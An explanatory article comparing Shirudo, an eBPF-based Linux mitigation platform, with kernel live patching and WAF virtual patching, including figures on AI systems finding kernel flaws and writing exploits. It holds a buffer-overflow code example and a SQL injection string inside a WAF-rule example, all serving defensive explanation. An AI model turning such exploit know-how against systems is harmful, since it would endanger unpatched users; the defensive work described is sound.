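# Shirudo compared with kernel live patching and virtual patching

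## The time between a flaw's discovery and its fix

Shirudo is an open-source security platform for Linux that OpenAI and the networking company Cisco released on November 23, 2026. It loads small signed programs into a running machine to block attacks on a particular flaw until the machine's owner installs the real fix. AI agents can write these programs.

Administrators had ways to reduce the risk during this period long before Shirudo. Kernel live patching replaces faulty code in a running operating system. Virtual patching stops attacks before they reach a vulnerable program, usually at a web application firewall (WAF), which inspects incoming web requests. Several security tools use eBPF, the Linux feature Shirudo also runs on, to stop suspicious behavior. What Shirudo adds depends on which flaws each method can address, whether it must wait for a finished fix, how fast it works, what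 it breaks and how well it has worked in practice. Shirudo has little practical record so far. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, described it as not yet production-ready.

### Kernel, user space and hooks

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and all other programs. Everything else, from a web server to a Java application, runs in user space, where a program can access only what the kernel allows. To open a file or send data over the network, a user-space program makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the job. The kernel checks the program's permissions and carries out the request or refuses it.

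This division determines what an attacker gains from a flaw. In a remote attack, someone with no account on the machine makes a program there misbehave by sending it something over the network, such as a malformed web request. In a local privilege escalation, an attacker who can already run code as an ordinary user exploits a flaw, often in the kernel, to become root, the Linux administrator account that can do anything. Intruders often use one after the other. They may get only the web server's modest permissions from a hole in a web application, then exploit a kernel flaw to take control of the whole machine. A local flaw is therefore a problem even on a server where every user is trustworthy.

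A hook is a point in running code where another program can attach to observe or change what happens. Linux has many, including security hooks, which the kernel calls before it opens a file, creates a network connection or does anything else an administrator might want to forbid.

eBPF is a Linux feature that runs small programs at set points inside the kernel. Faulty code in the kernel can normally crash the machine or corrupt its memory, so Linux does not take an eBPF program on trust. Before the program can run, a part of the kernel called the verifier works through the paths that the program might take. It rejects the program unless it can show that it will finish and will stay within the memory it may use. This protects the kernel from the program, but it doesn't protect anyone from a bad rule. An eBPF program that forbids every user to open any file could pass the verifier without trouble,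 and the machine would be useless.

### Three phases of exposure

The exposure window is the time from when someone can exploit a flaw until the fix runs on the machine in question. Its length differs from machine to machine, since some owners update weeks before others. It has three phases:

- the no-fix phase, in which no fix exists;
- the packaging phase, in which a fix exists but users cannot yet install it as an ordinary update;
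- the rollout phase, in which users can install the fix but it is not yet running everywhere.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw during the no-fix phase, and the flaw is then called a zero-day. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported a case from May 2026 in which attackers were taking over servers through a flaw in a plugin from the web server maker LiteSpeed. The company released an update two days after the first reports. More often, whoever found the flaw tells the developers privately, and both hope that nobody else finds it before the fix is ready.

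The packaging phase exists because few people run the Linux kernel exactly as its developers publish it. Most run a distribution, such as Ubuntu, which combines the kernel with thousands of other programs and often keeps its own modified, older version of the kernel. When the kernel's developers fix a flaw, the distribution's maintainers have to backport the fix, meaning copy it into that older version. They sometimes do this late or miss a fix. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, the guest is a researcher who looks for what he calls backport gaps, meaning security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a released version. Bressers remarks that such a search used to be very hard and is now very easy. This helps maintainers close the gaps, but attackers can run the same search.

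Distributions have responded by shipping faster. In September 2026 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) attributes the change to the number of bugs that AI now finds. A fix that goes out with the regular updates can still wait up to two weeks before its rollout begins.

Testing and deploying a patch can take days or weeks, according to *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* (Zorz, 2026). A new kernel can break a driver or slow down a database, so a careful operator tests it on a few machines before installing it on the rest. The patch may then have to wait for a maintenance window, the scheduled hours in which many organizations allow changes to systems that customers depend on. If the window is on Sunday night, a fix that passes its tests on Monday waits six days.

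The need to reboot is the other big obstacle. An ordinary kernel update takes effect only when the machine restarts into the new kernel, which interrupts everything running on it. Companies with large fleets therefore restart their servers in turns. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers that sit in front of other companies' websites, updates and reboots that network on a four-week cycle, according to *shirudo*, a slide deck by Shirudo's designers, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki. A fix for a user-space program is easier to apply because only that program has to restart, though restarting a busy database can still cause an outage.

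A flaw may remain exploitable even after every machine has received the patch. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of security fixes later prove incomplete or open to bypass. Owners who have installed such a fix wrongly believe that their machines are no longer exposed.

### What a stopgap can do

A stopgap is any measure that reduces exploitation of a flaw before the permanent fix is in place. There are basically three things it can do:

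- replace the faulty code, as when a live patch swaps a kernel function that forgets to check the length of its input for one that checks it;
- refuse an operation that the exploit needs, as when an eBPF program at a security hook stops ordinary users from opening a rarely used type of network socket;
- reject the malicious input, as when a WAF drops a web request that has database commands hidden in a form field.

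The three approaches differ in how early they can start. Replacing faulty code requires someone to work out the correct code first, and at that point a fix exists, so this approach is mostly useful while the fix is being packaged and rolled out. Refusing an operation or rejecting an input requires only that the defender understand the attack, so both can begin before a fix exists.

Protections that can be deployed before a fix is ready are less precise than the fix. An attack and a normal request may use the same operation, as Zorz points out, so blocking that operation outright can take the service offline. Input filters leave the faulty code in place, so an attacker can still reach it with a form of the input that the filter doesn't recognize. Filtering close to the flaw helps because the data there is in the form that the faulty code will use. Shirudo can do this. In its launch demonstration,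 against a Java flaw called Java4Shell, the protective program added an input check inside the running Java process.

### How AI has changed the pressure

Stopgaps matter more when there are more flaws to cover or when attackers exploit them sooner. In 2026 AI contributed to both, though the evidence is much stronger for the increase in flaws to cover than for faster exploitation.

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run of an automated pipeline that confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges for its models. Leong (2026) outlined how the pipeline worked in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Scout agents searched the source code for promising targets, and analyst agents read those targets closely and flagged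 suspicious logic. Triage agents tried to trigger each suspected bug in an isolated virtual machine. Exploit agents then tried to turn the real bugs into working attacks and drafted candidate patches for people to review.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a Russian-language report on Linux.org.ru, describes how OpenAI's AI agents examined 5,034 pieces of code, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of the kernel. They flagged 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. From these they built 1,169 working privilege escalation exploits, covering 948 distinct flaws. The exploits worked on an ordinary desktop distribution with its standard defenses on, including KASLR, which randomizes the kernel's layout in memory, and SMEP, which stops the kernel from executing user-space code. A successful exploit cost $359 on average to develop, and finding, confirming and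 patching one flaw cost about $1,279 in total.

Multiplying 948 by fourteen would not give a reliable figure for the whole kernel, because the scout agents chose that 7% for its promise. But these systems are improving quickly. In July 2026, a similar system running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 such flaws for about $514,000, or roughly $3,100 each. Three months later, the newer system found almost six times as many at less than half the cost per flaw. OpenAI had not released the model used in October, which gave defenders a lead of unknown length.

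Leong was too generous in writing that OpenAI had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 holes. The Linux.org.ru report counts 61 flaws with a fix in the main kernel when the study ended, 43 with a fix on the way and 299 under public discussion, and those totals include the work of other researchers. The other 545 had no public trace. The 299 may be the most worrying group, since anyone can read the discussion and users have no fix to install.

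Project Glasswing shows the same backlog on a larger scale. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected companies and researchers access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. By late May, Cimpanu reported, the project had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic rated or suspected 6,202 of them to be high or critical in severity. Almost 100 had patches. By November 2 the total had reached 37,966, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had recorded 11,813 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous eight weeks.

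VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found 442 entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanner and rated another six as low severity.

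Only two of the 442 listed flaws were exploited, which is a good reason not to treat all 37,966 findings as emergencies. It is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because more than 30,000 findings were still private and attackers can't look those up. VulnCheck's list is twice as long as the ledger's list of fixes, so the ledger probably undercounts fixes. By either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

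Glasswing's backlog is mostly in the no-fix phase. Figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, cover the later phases because they count CVEs that a kernel release fixes. TechSpot (2026) reported on his graph for the conference Kernel Recipes 2026. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 each had around 500 CVEs. The number rose to around 1,000 starting with 7.0, passed 1,500 in 7.2, and may exceed 2,000 in 7.3. AI tools caught most of the bugs in the recent releases.

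The Shirudo presentation cites a talk by Kroah-Hartman at the same conference for a rise from about 50 per week to about 33 per day. The slide gives no unit, but the numbers fit CVEs. A new kernel version appears every nine or ten weeks, so 500 CVEs per release is a little over 50 a week, and 33 a day would be 2,000 to 2,300 per release.

Most of these CVEs are minor, and many affect obsolete, little-used drivers. According to TechSpot, the maintainers eliminated dozens of CVEs by deleting a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone standard. But someone still has to sort the serious CVEs from the rest. Reports to the kernel's maintainers rose from two or three a week two years ago to between five and ten a day in 2026. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable." Operators have a similar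 problem, with three or four times as many fixes to assess per release and no more maintenance windows than before.

During packaging and rollout, an attacker can work from the published fix. Comparing the code before and after the change shows where the flaw was, which is why Markovic calls patches roadmaps for attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn much smaller public clues into working exploits. If he is right, embargoes (agreements to keep a flaw quiet until its fix is ready) protect users less than they used to.

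An experiment by Anthropic supports at least part of this. Its model Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla patched in Firefox 148. Asked to write exploits for these flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, the next model tested, succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more. These exploits ran against the engine's JavaScript shell, a smaller target than the full browser. Still, such exploits threaten only people who haven't updated, the same people who are exposed during the rollout phase.

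There are fewer cases from the field. The developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, patched a serious flaw on Wednesday, May 20, 2026, and warned that exploits might appear within hours or days. Cimpanu reported that attacks began that Friday. Nothing in the report links the attackers to AI, and one case can't show how soon attacks usually start. But a site that waited for a weekend maintenance window or tested the patch for three days would still have been unpatched by then. Fastabend and colleagues argue that companies built their deployment cycles for slow human adversaries. They consider even 24 hours too long for a critical bug and want a mitigation in place within a small fraction of that time.

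## Kernel live patching: replacing the faulty code

A live patch replaces faulty kernel functions, and an administrator can load it into a running kernel without a reboot. A function is a block of code that other code calls to do one job, such as copying a network packet. Once the live patch is active, calls to the faulty function run the corrected version, while programs keep running and network connections stay open. Fastabend and colleagues use the term loosely when they call Shirudo "BPF live-patching infra", because Shirudo leaves the kernel's own functions in use and attaches programs to them.

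In *An update on live kernel patching*, Edge (2017) reported on a talk by Jiri Kosina, who had developed one of the early live-patching systems for customers of the Linux company SUSE. Kosina explained that downtime is so expensive for data centers that they plan it many months ahead, but a zero-day needs to be fixed sooner. He saw live patching as an emergency measure for small security fixes, not as a way to replace the kernel bit by bit over the years.

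### From source fix to patched kernel

Live patching starts with a source patch, a text file that lists the lines of code to remove and the lines to add. kpatch, a set of tools that Red Hat released in 2014, compiles the kernel with and without the source patch and compares the machine code of each function in the two builds. It puts the changed functions into a kernel module, a file of code that the kernel can load while running. The administrator loads this module with one command. The module lists the functions it replaces, and the kernel looks up where each of them begins in memory.

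The kernel redirects calls with ftrace, its built-in function tracer, which developers normally use to record which functions run. The compiler leaves a small slot for ftrace at the start of nearly every kernel function. Livepatch, the part of the kernel that manages live patches, uses the slot in the faulty function to call its own handler. Whenever code calls the faulty function, the handler runs first and makes the processor continue at the new function's address.

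The slot has to be at the very beginning of the old function, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page explains. At that point the old function has not yet changed its arguments (the values the caller passed to it) or the stack (the memory that keeps track of unfinished calls), so the new function starts just as it would if the caller had called it directly.

Unlike an eBPF program, a live patch is ordinary kernel code that no verifier checks. kpatch's developers warn that using it may cause kernel crashes, spontaneous reboots and data loss. If a faulty live patch doesn't crash the machine, the administrator can disable it, and calls go back to the original function.

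The module changes only the kernel in memory. The copy on disk still has the flaw, so a machine that crashes and restarts into the same kernel is vulnerable again unless it reloads the live patch. kpatch can reload it automatically at startup. If another flaw turns up, the usual practice is to build a cumulative live patch that contains both fixes and replaces the first patch. The live patch is no longer needed once the owner reboots into an updated kernel that includes the fixes.

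### A call already in progress

Take a simplified driver function that stores a label for a device. The caller supplies a text and its length. The function waits until the device is ready and copies the text into a 64-byte buffer. The original never compares the length with the size of the buffer, so a caller who passes 200 bytes overwrites 136 bytes of whatever lies next to it in memory. The fix adds two lines:

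```c
int set_label(struct device *dev, const char *text, size_t len)
{
    char buf[64];

    if (len > sizeof(buf))      /* new */
        return -EINVAL;         /* new */

    if (wait_until_ready(dev))
        return -EINTR;
    memcpy(buf, text, len);
    return store_label(dev, buf, len);
}
```

Suppose the administrator loads the live patch while two tasks (running programs, or threads of them) are in the kernel. Task A, which belongs to an attacker, has already called `set_label` with 200 bytes and is waiting for the device. Task B is asleep in an unrelated part of the kernel. Livepatch examines B's stack, finds no unfinished call to `set_label` and switches B to the new code immediately. If B later calls `set_label` with 200 bytes, it gets an error.

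Task A is already past the slot at the start of the function, so ftrace can't redirect it. Its call continues in the old code, and if the device becomes ready, the copy overruns the buffer despite the live patch. Livepatch switches A to the new code only after A has left the kernel, so A's next attempt fails. A live patch can't stop an attack that is already inside the faulty function, and it does nothing about attacks that succeeded before it was applied.

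If the device never became ready, A could stay in the old function for days. In such cases, livepatch sends a fake signal every 15 seconds to the tasks that are delaying the switch. A real signal interrupts a program to deliver a message, such as a request to stop, but the fake one only wakes the task. Here `wait_until_ready` would report the interruption, `set_label` would return before copying anything, and livepatch would switch A as it left the kernel.

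### Why livepatch switches whole tasks

The new `set_label` takes the same arguments as the old one and does the same job, so any mixture of old and new calls would work. The length check would therefore be safe even without livepatch's consistency model, a set of rules for when a task may start using the new code. Many security fixes are like this, but others change several functions that depend on each other, and these do need the consistency model.

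Suppose a bigger fix changes both `set_label` and `store_label` so that the length passed from one to the other counts four-byte words instead of bytes. Task A is waiting in the old `set_label`, this time with a harmless 64-byte label. If the kernel redirected every call at once, the patch would create a new security flaw, because the old `set_label` would pass 64 to the new `store_label`, which would treat it as 64 words and read 256 bytes from a 64-byte buffer.

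Livepatch prevents this by recording whether each task uses the old code or the new. The ftrace handler checks this record at every redirected call. Task A has an unfinished call to `set_label` on its stack, so it keeps using the old versions of both functions until that call returns.

Livepatch has two main ways to find a safe moment to switch a task. It first checks the stacks of sleeping tasks and switches every task whose stack contains none of the affected functions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this switches most or all tasks on the first try. The remaining tasks switch when they return to user space, because a task that leaves the kernel has no unfinished function calls there. New tasks inherit the patch state of the task that created them. The transition usually takes a few seconds.

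During those seconds, some tasks run old code and others run new code, and they may share data. Suppose the old code takes lock 1 and then lock 2, and a fix reverses the order. A task running the old code can hold lock 1 while waiting for lock 2, and a task running the new code can hold lock 2 while waiting for lock 1, so neither ever continues. Switching tasks one at a time can't prevent this. Vojtech Pavlik of SUSE raised the problem in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *Kernel Live Patching*, and guessed that it affected "probably much less than 10%" of cases.

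A newer figure roughly fits that guess. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 fixed kernel bugs reported by syzbot, Google's automated system for crashing the kernel with generated inputs, and found that 10.9% of the fixes edited locking or memory-ordering code. Many of these edits, such as adding a lock inside a single function, are harmless for live patching, so the share that would cause a deadlock should be smaller.

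### From Ksplice to livepatch

Jeff Arnold, then at MIT, announced Ksplice, the first live-patching system for Linux, in April 2008. Ksplice briefly stopped the whole machine and checked every task's stack for the function to be replaced. If it found the function there, it let the machine resume and tried again later. Oracle bought the company behind Ksplice in 2011 and closed the source code.

Two open replacements appeared in 2014. Red Hat's kpatch also stopped the machine and inspected the stacks. SUSE's kGraft moved each task to the new code when the task entered or left the kernel, without stopping the machine. According to Kosina, this normally took milliseconds for the whole machine. Developers of the two systems met at a conference in Düsseldorf that year and agreed on a shared base, which entered the main kernel in February 2015 as livepatch. It redirected calls through ftrace but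 could handle only simple patches at first. Its later consistency model combined kGraft's task-by-task switching with kpatch's stack checks.

The stack checks need to know which function called which, but compiled code doesn't always leave a clear record of this. A wrong reading could make livepatch switch a task too early, and the older ways of reading the stack were either slow or unreliable. Josh Poimboeuf, a kernel developer, solved this for ordinary PC and server processors with ORC, a compact set of records added in Linux 4.14.

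The best-known evidence on how many flaws live patching can fix also comes from Ksplice. Arnold and Frans Kaashoek tested it on the 64 significant kernel vulnerabilities from May 2005 to May 2008 and published the evaluation in 2009. *Ksplice* (Arnold, 2008) had already reported that the system could correct all of them, 88% without any new code. For each of the other 12%, a programmer had to write about 20 additional lines. That makes 56 flaws that needed no new code and 8 that needed about 160 lines in total.

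Corbet (2008), in *Ksplice and kreplace*, gave the count as 65, a negligible difference, and noted that it left out denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The result is good evidence that live patching can correct nearly any serious kernel flaw once a fix exists. But Ksplice's own developers ran the test, with all the time they wanted and a thorough knowledge of the tool, so it is little evidence of how fast an ordinary team could do the same. The test also covered only about 21 flaws a year, and the kernel now gets more CVEs than that in a day, though most are minor.

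Arnold hoped to go further and apply every bug fix in a stable kernel series to running machines, a goal Corbet called ambitious. By Kosina's talk nine years later, the aim was much more modest.

### What live patches have trouble changing

The 8 difficult cases in the Ksplice evaluation needed extra code because a live patch replaces functions but does not change the data that the old functions left in memory. One of the flaws studied, CVE-2008-0007, arose because some drivers did not set a flag that stops a program from enlarging certain regions of memory. The corrected drivers set the flag on every new region, but not on regions that already existed. Ksplice's developers therefore added a function that set the flag on all existing regions while the machine was stopped.

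Adding a field to a data structure is harder, because the objects already in memory have no room for it. The usual solution is a shadow variable, which is separate memory that the kernel finds by looking up the object it belongs to. kpatch's *Patch author guide* works through CVE-2014-2706, a flaw in the Wi-Fi code. The fix added a lock to the record that the kernel keeps for each connected device. The live patch instead stores the lock for each newly connected device in a shadow variable. For devices that connected earlier, the patched code runs without a lock, so they remain exposed to the original bug until they reconnect. Corbet thought shadow structures tiresome to write and likely to introduce bugs of their own.

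Inlining also makes faulty code harder to replace. To make programs run faster, compilers often copy the body of a short function into each function that calls it. The faulty code then exists in several places, and there may be no call left for ftrace to redirect. For this reason, kpatch compares machine code instead of source code and replaces every function whose machine code has changed. A one-line fix can therefore replace several functions that the source patch doesn't edit.

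Live patching doesn't work on some code. Ftrace can't redirect functions written by hand in assembly language or functions that developers have excluded from tracing, including ftrace's own. Replacing code that runs only at startup has no effect, because that code has already run by the time the live patch is applied. If it set up hardware incorrectly, a live patch may not be able to correct the setup.

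A transition can also get stuck. Kernel threads, which do the kernel's own housekeeping, never return to user space, so on processors without reliable stack traces livepatch has few chances to switch them. A task that sleeps inside an affected function can block the transition indefinitely. The administrator can force the remaining tasks over to the new code, but this gives up the consistency model's protection. The Linux kernel documentation advises getting clearance from the patch's supplier before forcing it, then planning a reboot and applying no more live patches until the reboot.

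Each kernel version also needs its own build of a live patch, because the patch contains machine code made to fit one kernel. A different version or compiler setting can change which functions the compiler inlines. A distributor that supports ten kernel versions has to build and test the same fix ten times.

Live patches can also interfere with monitoring. Many tracing and security programs observe the kernel by attaching probes to its functions. If a live patch redirects calls away from a function, some probes inside it stop running. The program of *Live Patching MC* (2026), a developer meeting at the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, includes three contributions on such conflicts. In one abstract, Kris Van Hees of Oracle writes that a sudden lack of trace data is often the only sign of a problem. An operator who relies on eBPF security tools could therefore patch a flaw and no longer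 see part of an attack.

Livepatch's greatest limit is that it works only on the kernel, so it cannot fix a flaw in a web server, a database or a Java application. Kosina considered live patching user-space programs possible but much harder, because developers build them with many different compilers and it is less clear when it would be safe to switch to the new code. *The Case for DBMS Live Patching* (2024) describes a research system that patches running databases. The system creates a second version of the database's memory, which shares everything with the first except the patched code, and moves the database's threads to it. The system needs a modified Linux kernel and supports only programs written in C.

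### Waiting for the source fix

Ksplice, which Arnold (2008) first announced in *A system for rebootless kernel security updates*, requires a source patch and the source code of the running kernel. The tools that followed require the same two inputs. Live patching can't help during the no-fix phase because there is no source patch to compile. It can shorten the rollout phase, by most of a month on a network that reboots as slowly as Cloudflare's.

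The kernel doesn't check whether the new function is an official fix, so an engineer in a hurry could load a version of `set_label` that returns an error to every caller. This would block the attack along with every legitimate use of the function. An eBPF program at a suitable hook can also refuse the operation, with less risk, because the verifier checks the program before it runs.

Bai and colleagues report that the median time to fix a syzbot bug was 33 days when the fix belonged in the same part of the kernel as the crash, which is the typical case, and 55 days when it belonged elsewhere. Most syzbot bugs are not emergencies, and maintainers move much faster on a flaw that attackers are exploiting, so these figures overstate the wait for the most urgent fixes. They are more relevant to the hundreds of flaws that AI systems now report at once, all of which need attention from the same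 maintainers.

Any mistake in a fix also ends up in the live patch. At least 4.1% of the fixes in the study repaired an earlier fix from the same collection. In one case, a patch kept a network object in memory while the kernel was using it, but some connections don't have such an object, so a second patch had to add a check for that. A company that had live-patched its servers with the first version would have needed a second live patch.

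### What distributors offer

A live patch that builds successfully may still be unsafe to load, and according to kpatch's guide, a kernel expert must analyze each one in depth. Most organizations therefore get their live patches from the company that supplies their kernel. SUSE, Red Hat and Oracle provide them for their own distributions, and TuxCare sells a service called KernelCare that covers several distributions.

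Canonical's *Patch lifecycle* describes the live patching service for Ubuntu, which covers only flaws of high or critical severity. The kernel team writes the ordinary fix, and a separate team turns it into live patches, starting with the simpler ones. A live patch can be much more complex than the fix it comes from. The team loads each live patch on a virtual machine running the matching kernel, then runs regression tests to see whether anything that used to work has broken.

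Canonical releases the live patch first to free users of Ubuntu Pro, its subscription service, in steps such as 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of machines. A program on each machine checks the patch's signature, loads the patch and sends health reports to Canonical 1, 5 and 15 minutes after the kernel applies it. If many machines report errors, Canonical can withdraw the patch. If there are no crashes or complaints, Canonical releases it to paying customers next.

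In effect, free users test live patches for paying customers, who get them later but with less risk of a crash. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a paying customer might prefer to get the patch when free users do. Canonical doesn't commit to a deadline in its description, and because of the order in which it works, flaws with the most complicated fixes stay unpatched longest.

Limiting live patches to high and critical flaws makes sense given the work involved, but a flaw that Canonical rates as medium stays unpatched until the next reboot, even if an attacker could combine it with another one to take over the machine. Red Hat (2025) called live patching "indispensable" for critical systems because of AI-powered attacks and the growing number of CVEs. However, Red Hat has a product to promote, and more CVEs also make live patching harder, since experts have to analyze every patch.

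Users of purely volunteer-run distributions have fewer options. *TuxTape* (2025), presented at the open-source conference FOSDEM, describes a set of tools for creating, building and deploying live patches without a commercial supplier. Its developers started the project because they found no good open-source solution. At Debian, one of the largest volunteer distributions, the closest thing they found was little more than a sample patch.

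### klp-build and the use of AI

In December 2025, the kernel's developers accepted klp-build, a tool for building live patches, for Linux 6.19. *livepatch/klp-build* (Poimboeuf, 2025) describes much the same steps as kpatch uses, but the tool is a complete rewrite that draws on more than twelve years of experience with kpatch. Because klp-build is part of the kernel's source code, its developers can update it together with the kernel, while kpatch's developers worked outside that code and had to catch up with each new version.

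*Merge tag 'objtool-core-2025-12-01'* (2025), which announced the change, lists several practical improvements. klp-build works with kernels that the compiler has optimized as a whole, a process that rearranges code across files. It also avoids a common false alarm. Some kernel functions contain their own line numbers for error messages, so adding two lines near the top of a file used to make functions further down look changed. klp-build preserves the original numbers, which keeps those functions out of the live patch.

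The kpatch project has stopped adding features and won't fix bugs for newer kernels. According to its notice, klp-build is ready only for x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Support for arm64, which many cloud servers use, was still in development. Lawrence and Liu (2026), in *Testing klp-build*, called an automated test suite the logical next step. In their experience with kpatch, the vast majority of new bugs came from the part that compares the two builds and matches their functions, and differences between compiler versions can easily cause unnoticed errors there.

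AI has had little visible part in making live patches. The organizers of the October 2026 live-patching meeting suggested "Use AI to help build live patch" as a topic, but none of the talks in the program is about it. *From CVE to Fix in Minutes* (Bansal, 2026), a proposal for the same conference, covers using AI to find and fix flaws in distributions and to backport the fixes, but it concerns ordinary updates rather than live patches.

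AI may still help live patching most by writing the source patch. OpenAI's pipeline already writes candidate source patches for the kernel flaws it finds, and klp-build needs a source patch to build a live patch. If the source patch is correct and changes no data structures, the build is automatic. The expert review that kpatch's guide requires would then take most of the remaining time. Bai and colleagues found strong evidence that language models can produce candidate patches, but only limited evidence that they can tell whether a fix is complete. A reviewer of a live patch has to judge whether the fix is complete and also consider what happens to the tasks and data already in memory.

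## Virtual patching: filtering requests at a web application firewall

A virtual patch is a rule, enforced outside the vulnerable program, that blocks attacks on a known flaw without changing the program's code. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on web security, defines virtual patching in its *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* as a "security policy enforcement layer" that stops and reports attempts to exploit a known vulnerability.

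The definition covers anything outside the vulnerable code that blocks exploitation of a known flaw, including an eBPF program that refuses an operation. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices* traces the term to the makers of intrusion prevention systems, which search many kinds of network traffic for attacks. Today people mostly use the term for a rule in a web application firewall (WAF). The WAF may be a plugin in the web server, a separate machine in front of it, or a service such as Cloudflare's.

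### How a WAF applies a rule

A web request has an address, headers that describe it, and often a body containing data the user submitted. The WAF parses the request by splitting it into these parts and undoing any encoding, then compares the parts with its rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev et al., 2025) breaks a rule down into a field, an operator, a value and an action. For example, if the parameter `user_input` (field) contains (operator) the database command `DROP TABLE` (value), the WAF blocks the request (action). Other actions include logging the request and showing the visitor a CAPTCHA.

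Most WAFs come with general rules against common kinds of attack. Many vendors base theirs on OWASP's free Core Rule Set, which gives a request points for each suspicious pattern and blocks it when the total reaches a threshold. In *WAPP* (2026), a study from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt, the Core Rule Set blocked all five standard attacks at the recommended threshold of 5 and none of them at 100.

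A virtual patch covers one flaw, so it can be stricter than a general rule. It can use a denylist, which blocks input that matches a description of an attack, or an allowlist, which blocks everything except input that matches a description of valid input. According to OWASP, denylist rules are usually quicker to write but easier to evade.

### A rule for a parameter that should be a number

OWASP's example is a flaw in a shopping-cart plugin for WordPress, a system for running websites. One of the plugin's scripts exports subscribers and takes a number called `reqID` from the web address. The script doesn't check the value before using it in a database query. Suppose the query contains `WHERE id = '1'`, where the 1 came from the visitor. The published attack sends `1' or 1='1` instead of a number, which changes the query to this:

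```sql
WHERE id = '1' or 1='1'
```

Since 1 equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. This kind of attack is called SQL injection because the query is written in SQL.

A valid `reqID` contains only digits, so the allowlist rule is short. In simplified form:

```text
if   the path contains /exportsubscribers.php
and  reqID does not match ^[0-9]+$
then block
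```

The pattern `^[0-9]+$` matches only strings of one or more digits, so the WAF allows `1042`. It blocks the attack, which contains apostrophes, spaces and letters, and every other attack that needs anything besides digits. OWASP adds a rule that blocks requests with more than one `reqID`. Programs differ in how they handle a repeated parameter, so without this rule the WAF could check one value while the application uses another.

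The denylist version blocks any `reqID` that contains an apostrophe. This stops the published attack, but whoever writes the rule has to be sure that no variant works without an apostrophe.

OWASP recommends running a new rule in log-only mode first, to see which normal requests it would have blocked. An administrator might discover that another page on the site legitimately sends the word `all` as the `reqID`. But a rule in log-only mode doesn't block any requests, so during an attack the administrator has to weigh the risk of breaking the site against the risk of leaving it open to attack.

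Allowlists work much less well for free text than for fields with a restricted format. *WAPP* describes a system that learns allowlist rules from a site's traffic. The researchers tried 11 modified attacks on the Core Rule Set, and five got through. The learned rules blocked all five in both a page-number field and a search field that accepted only letters, digits and spaces. On a comment field, however, the learned rule blocked 39 of 50 legitimate comments. It would have rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and the exclamation mark. A rule written by a language model blocked only 13 of the 50 but let two of ten attacks through.

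Learning from live traffic also gives attackers a chance to influence the rules. When 0.5% of the training requests for a username field were malicious and nothing filtered them out, the learned rule was broken by the study's definition.

### Why a rule can be fast and doesn't need a fix

A WAF rule is a few lines of data. Adding one doesn't require rebuilding or restarting the application, and one change at the WAF protects every server behind it. A new security rule reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025), and the whole network in under 30 seconds, according to its *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026).

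Writing the rule takes longer. Cloudflare's traditional target was 12 hours from the first working demonstration of an attack to a live rule, which the company now considers too slow. The usual fix still takes much longer than that. OWASP argues that halving the risk in ten minutes is better than removing it in 48 hours. This is right as long as the operator still installs the real fix later.

Defenders can write a rule before a fix is available. OWASP recommends starting with a working attack and replacing one part at a time with a random value. If the attack still succeeds, the rule should ignore that part. Every attack of this kind must contain the remaining parts, so the defender looks in them for something that never occurs in normal traffic.

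People who skip this work tend to write rules that match one exploit instead of the flaw. OWASP gives the example of a rule for Cacti, a program that graphs network data. The rule looked for the words UNION and SELECT in the request's address. Other kinds of SQL injection don't use those words, and many applications also accept parameters in the request body, which the rule didn't check. Since both are ordinary English words, the rule could also block harmless requests.

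OWASP considers virtual patching ideal for injection flaws and less reliable for others. Some flaws don't suit it at all. For example, if an application doesn't check who owns an invoice, a request for someone else's invoice looks just like a request for one's own.

### When the WAF and the application read a request differently

A rule works only if the WAF extracts the same data from the request as the application does. OWASP therefore advises that a WAF be at least as flexible as the web server behind it. If the server accepts a slightly malformed request that the WAF can't parse, the WAF may miss an attack in it.

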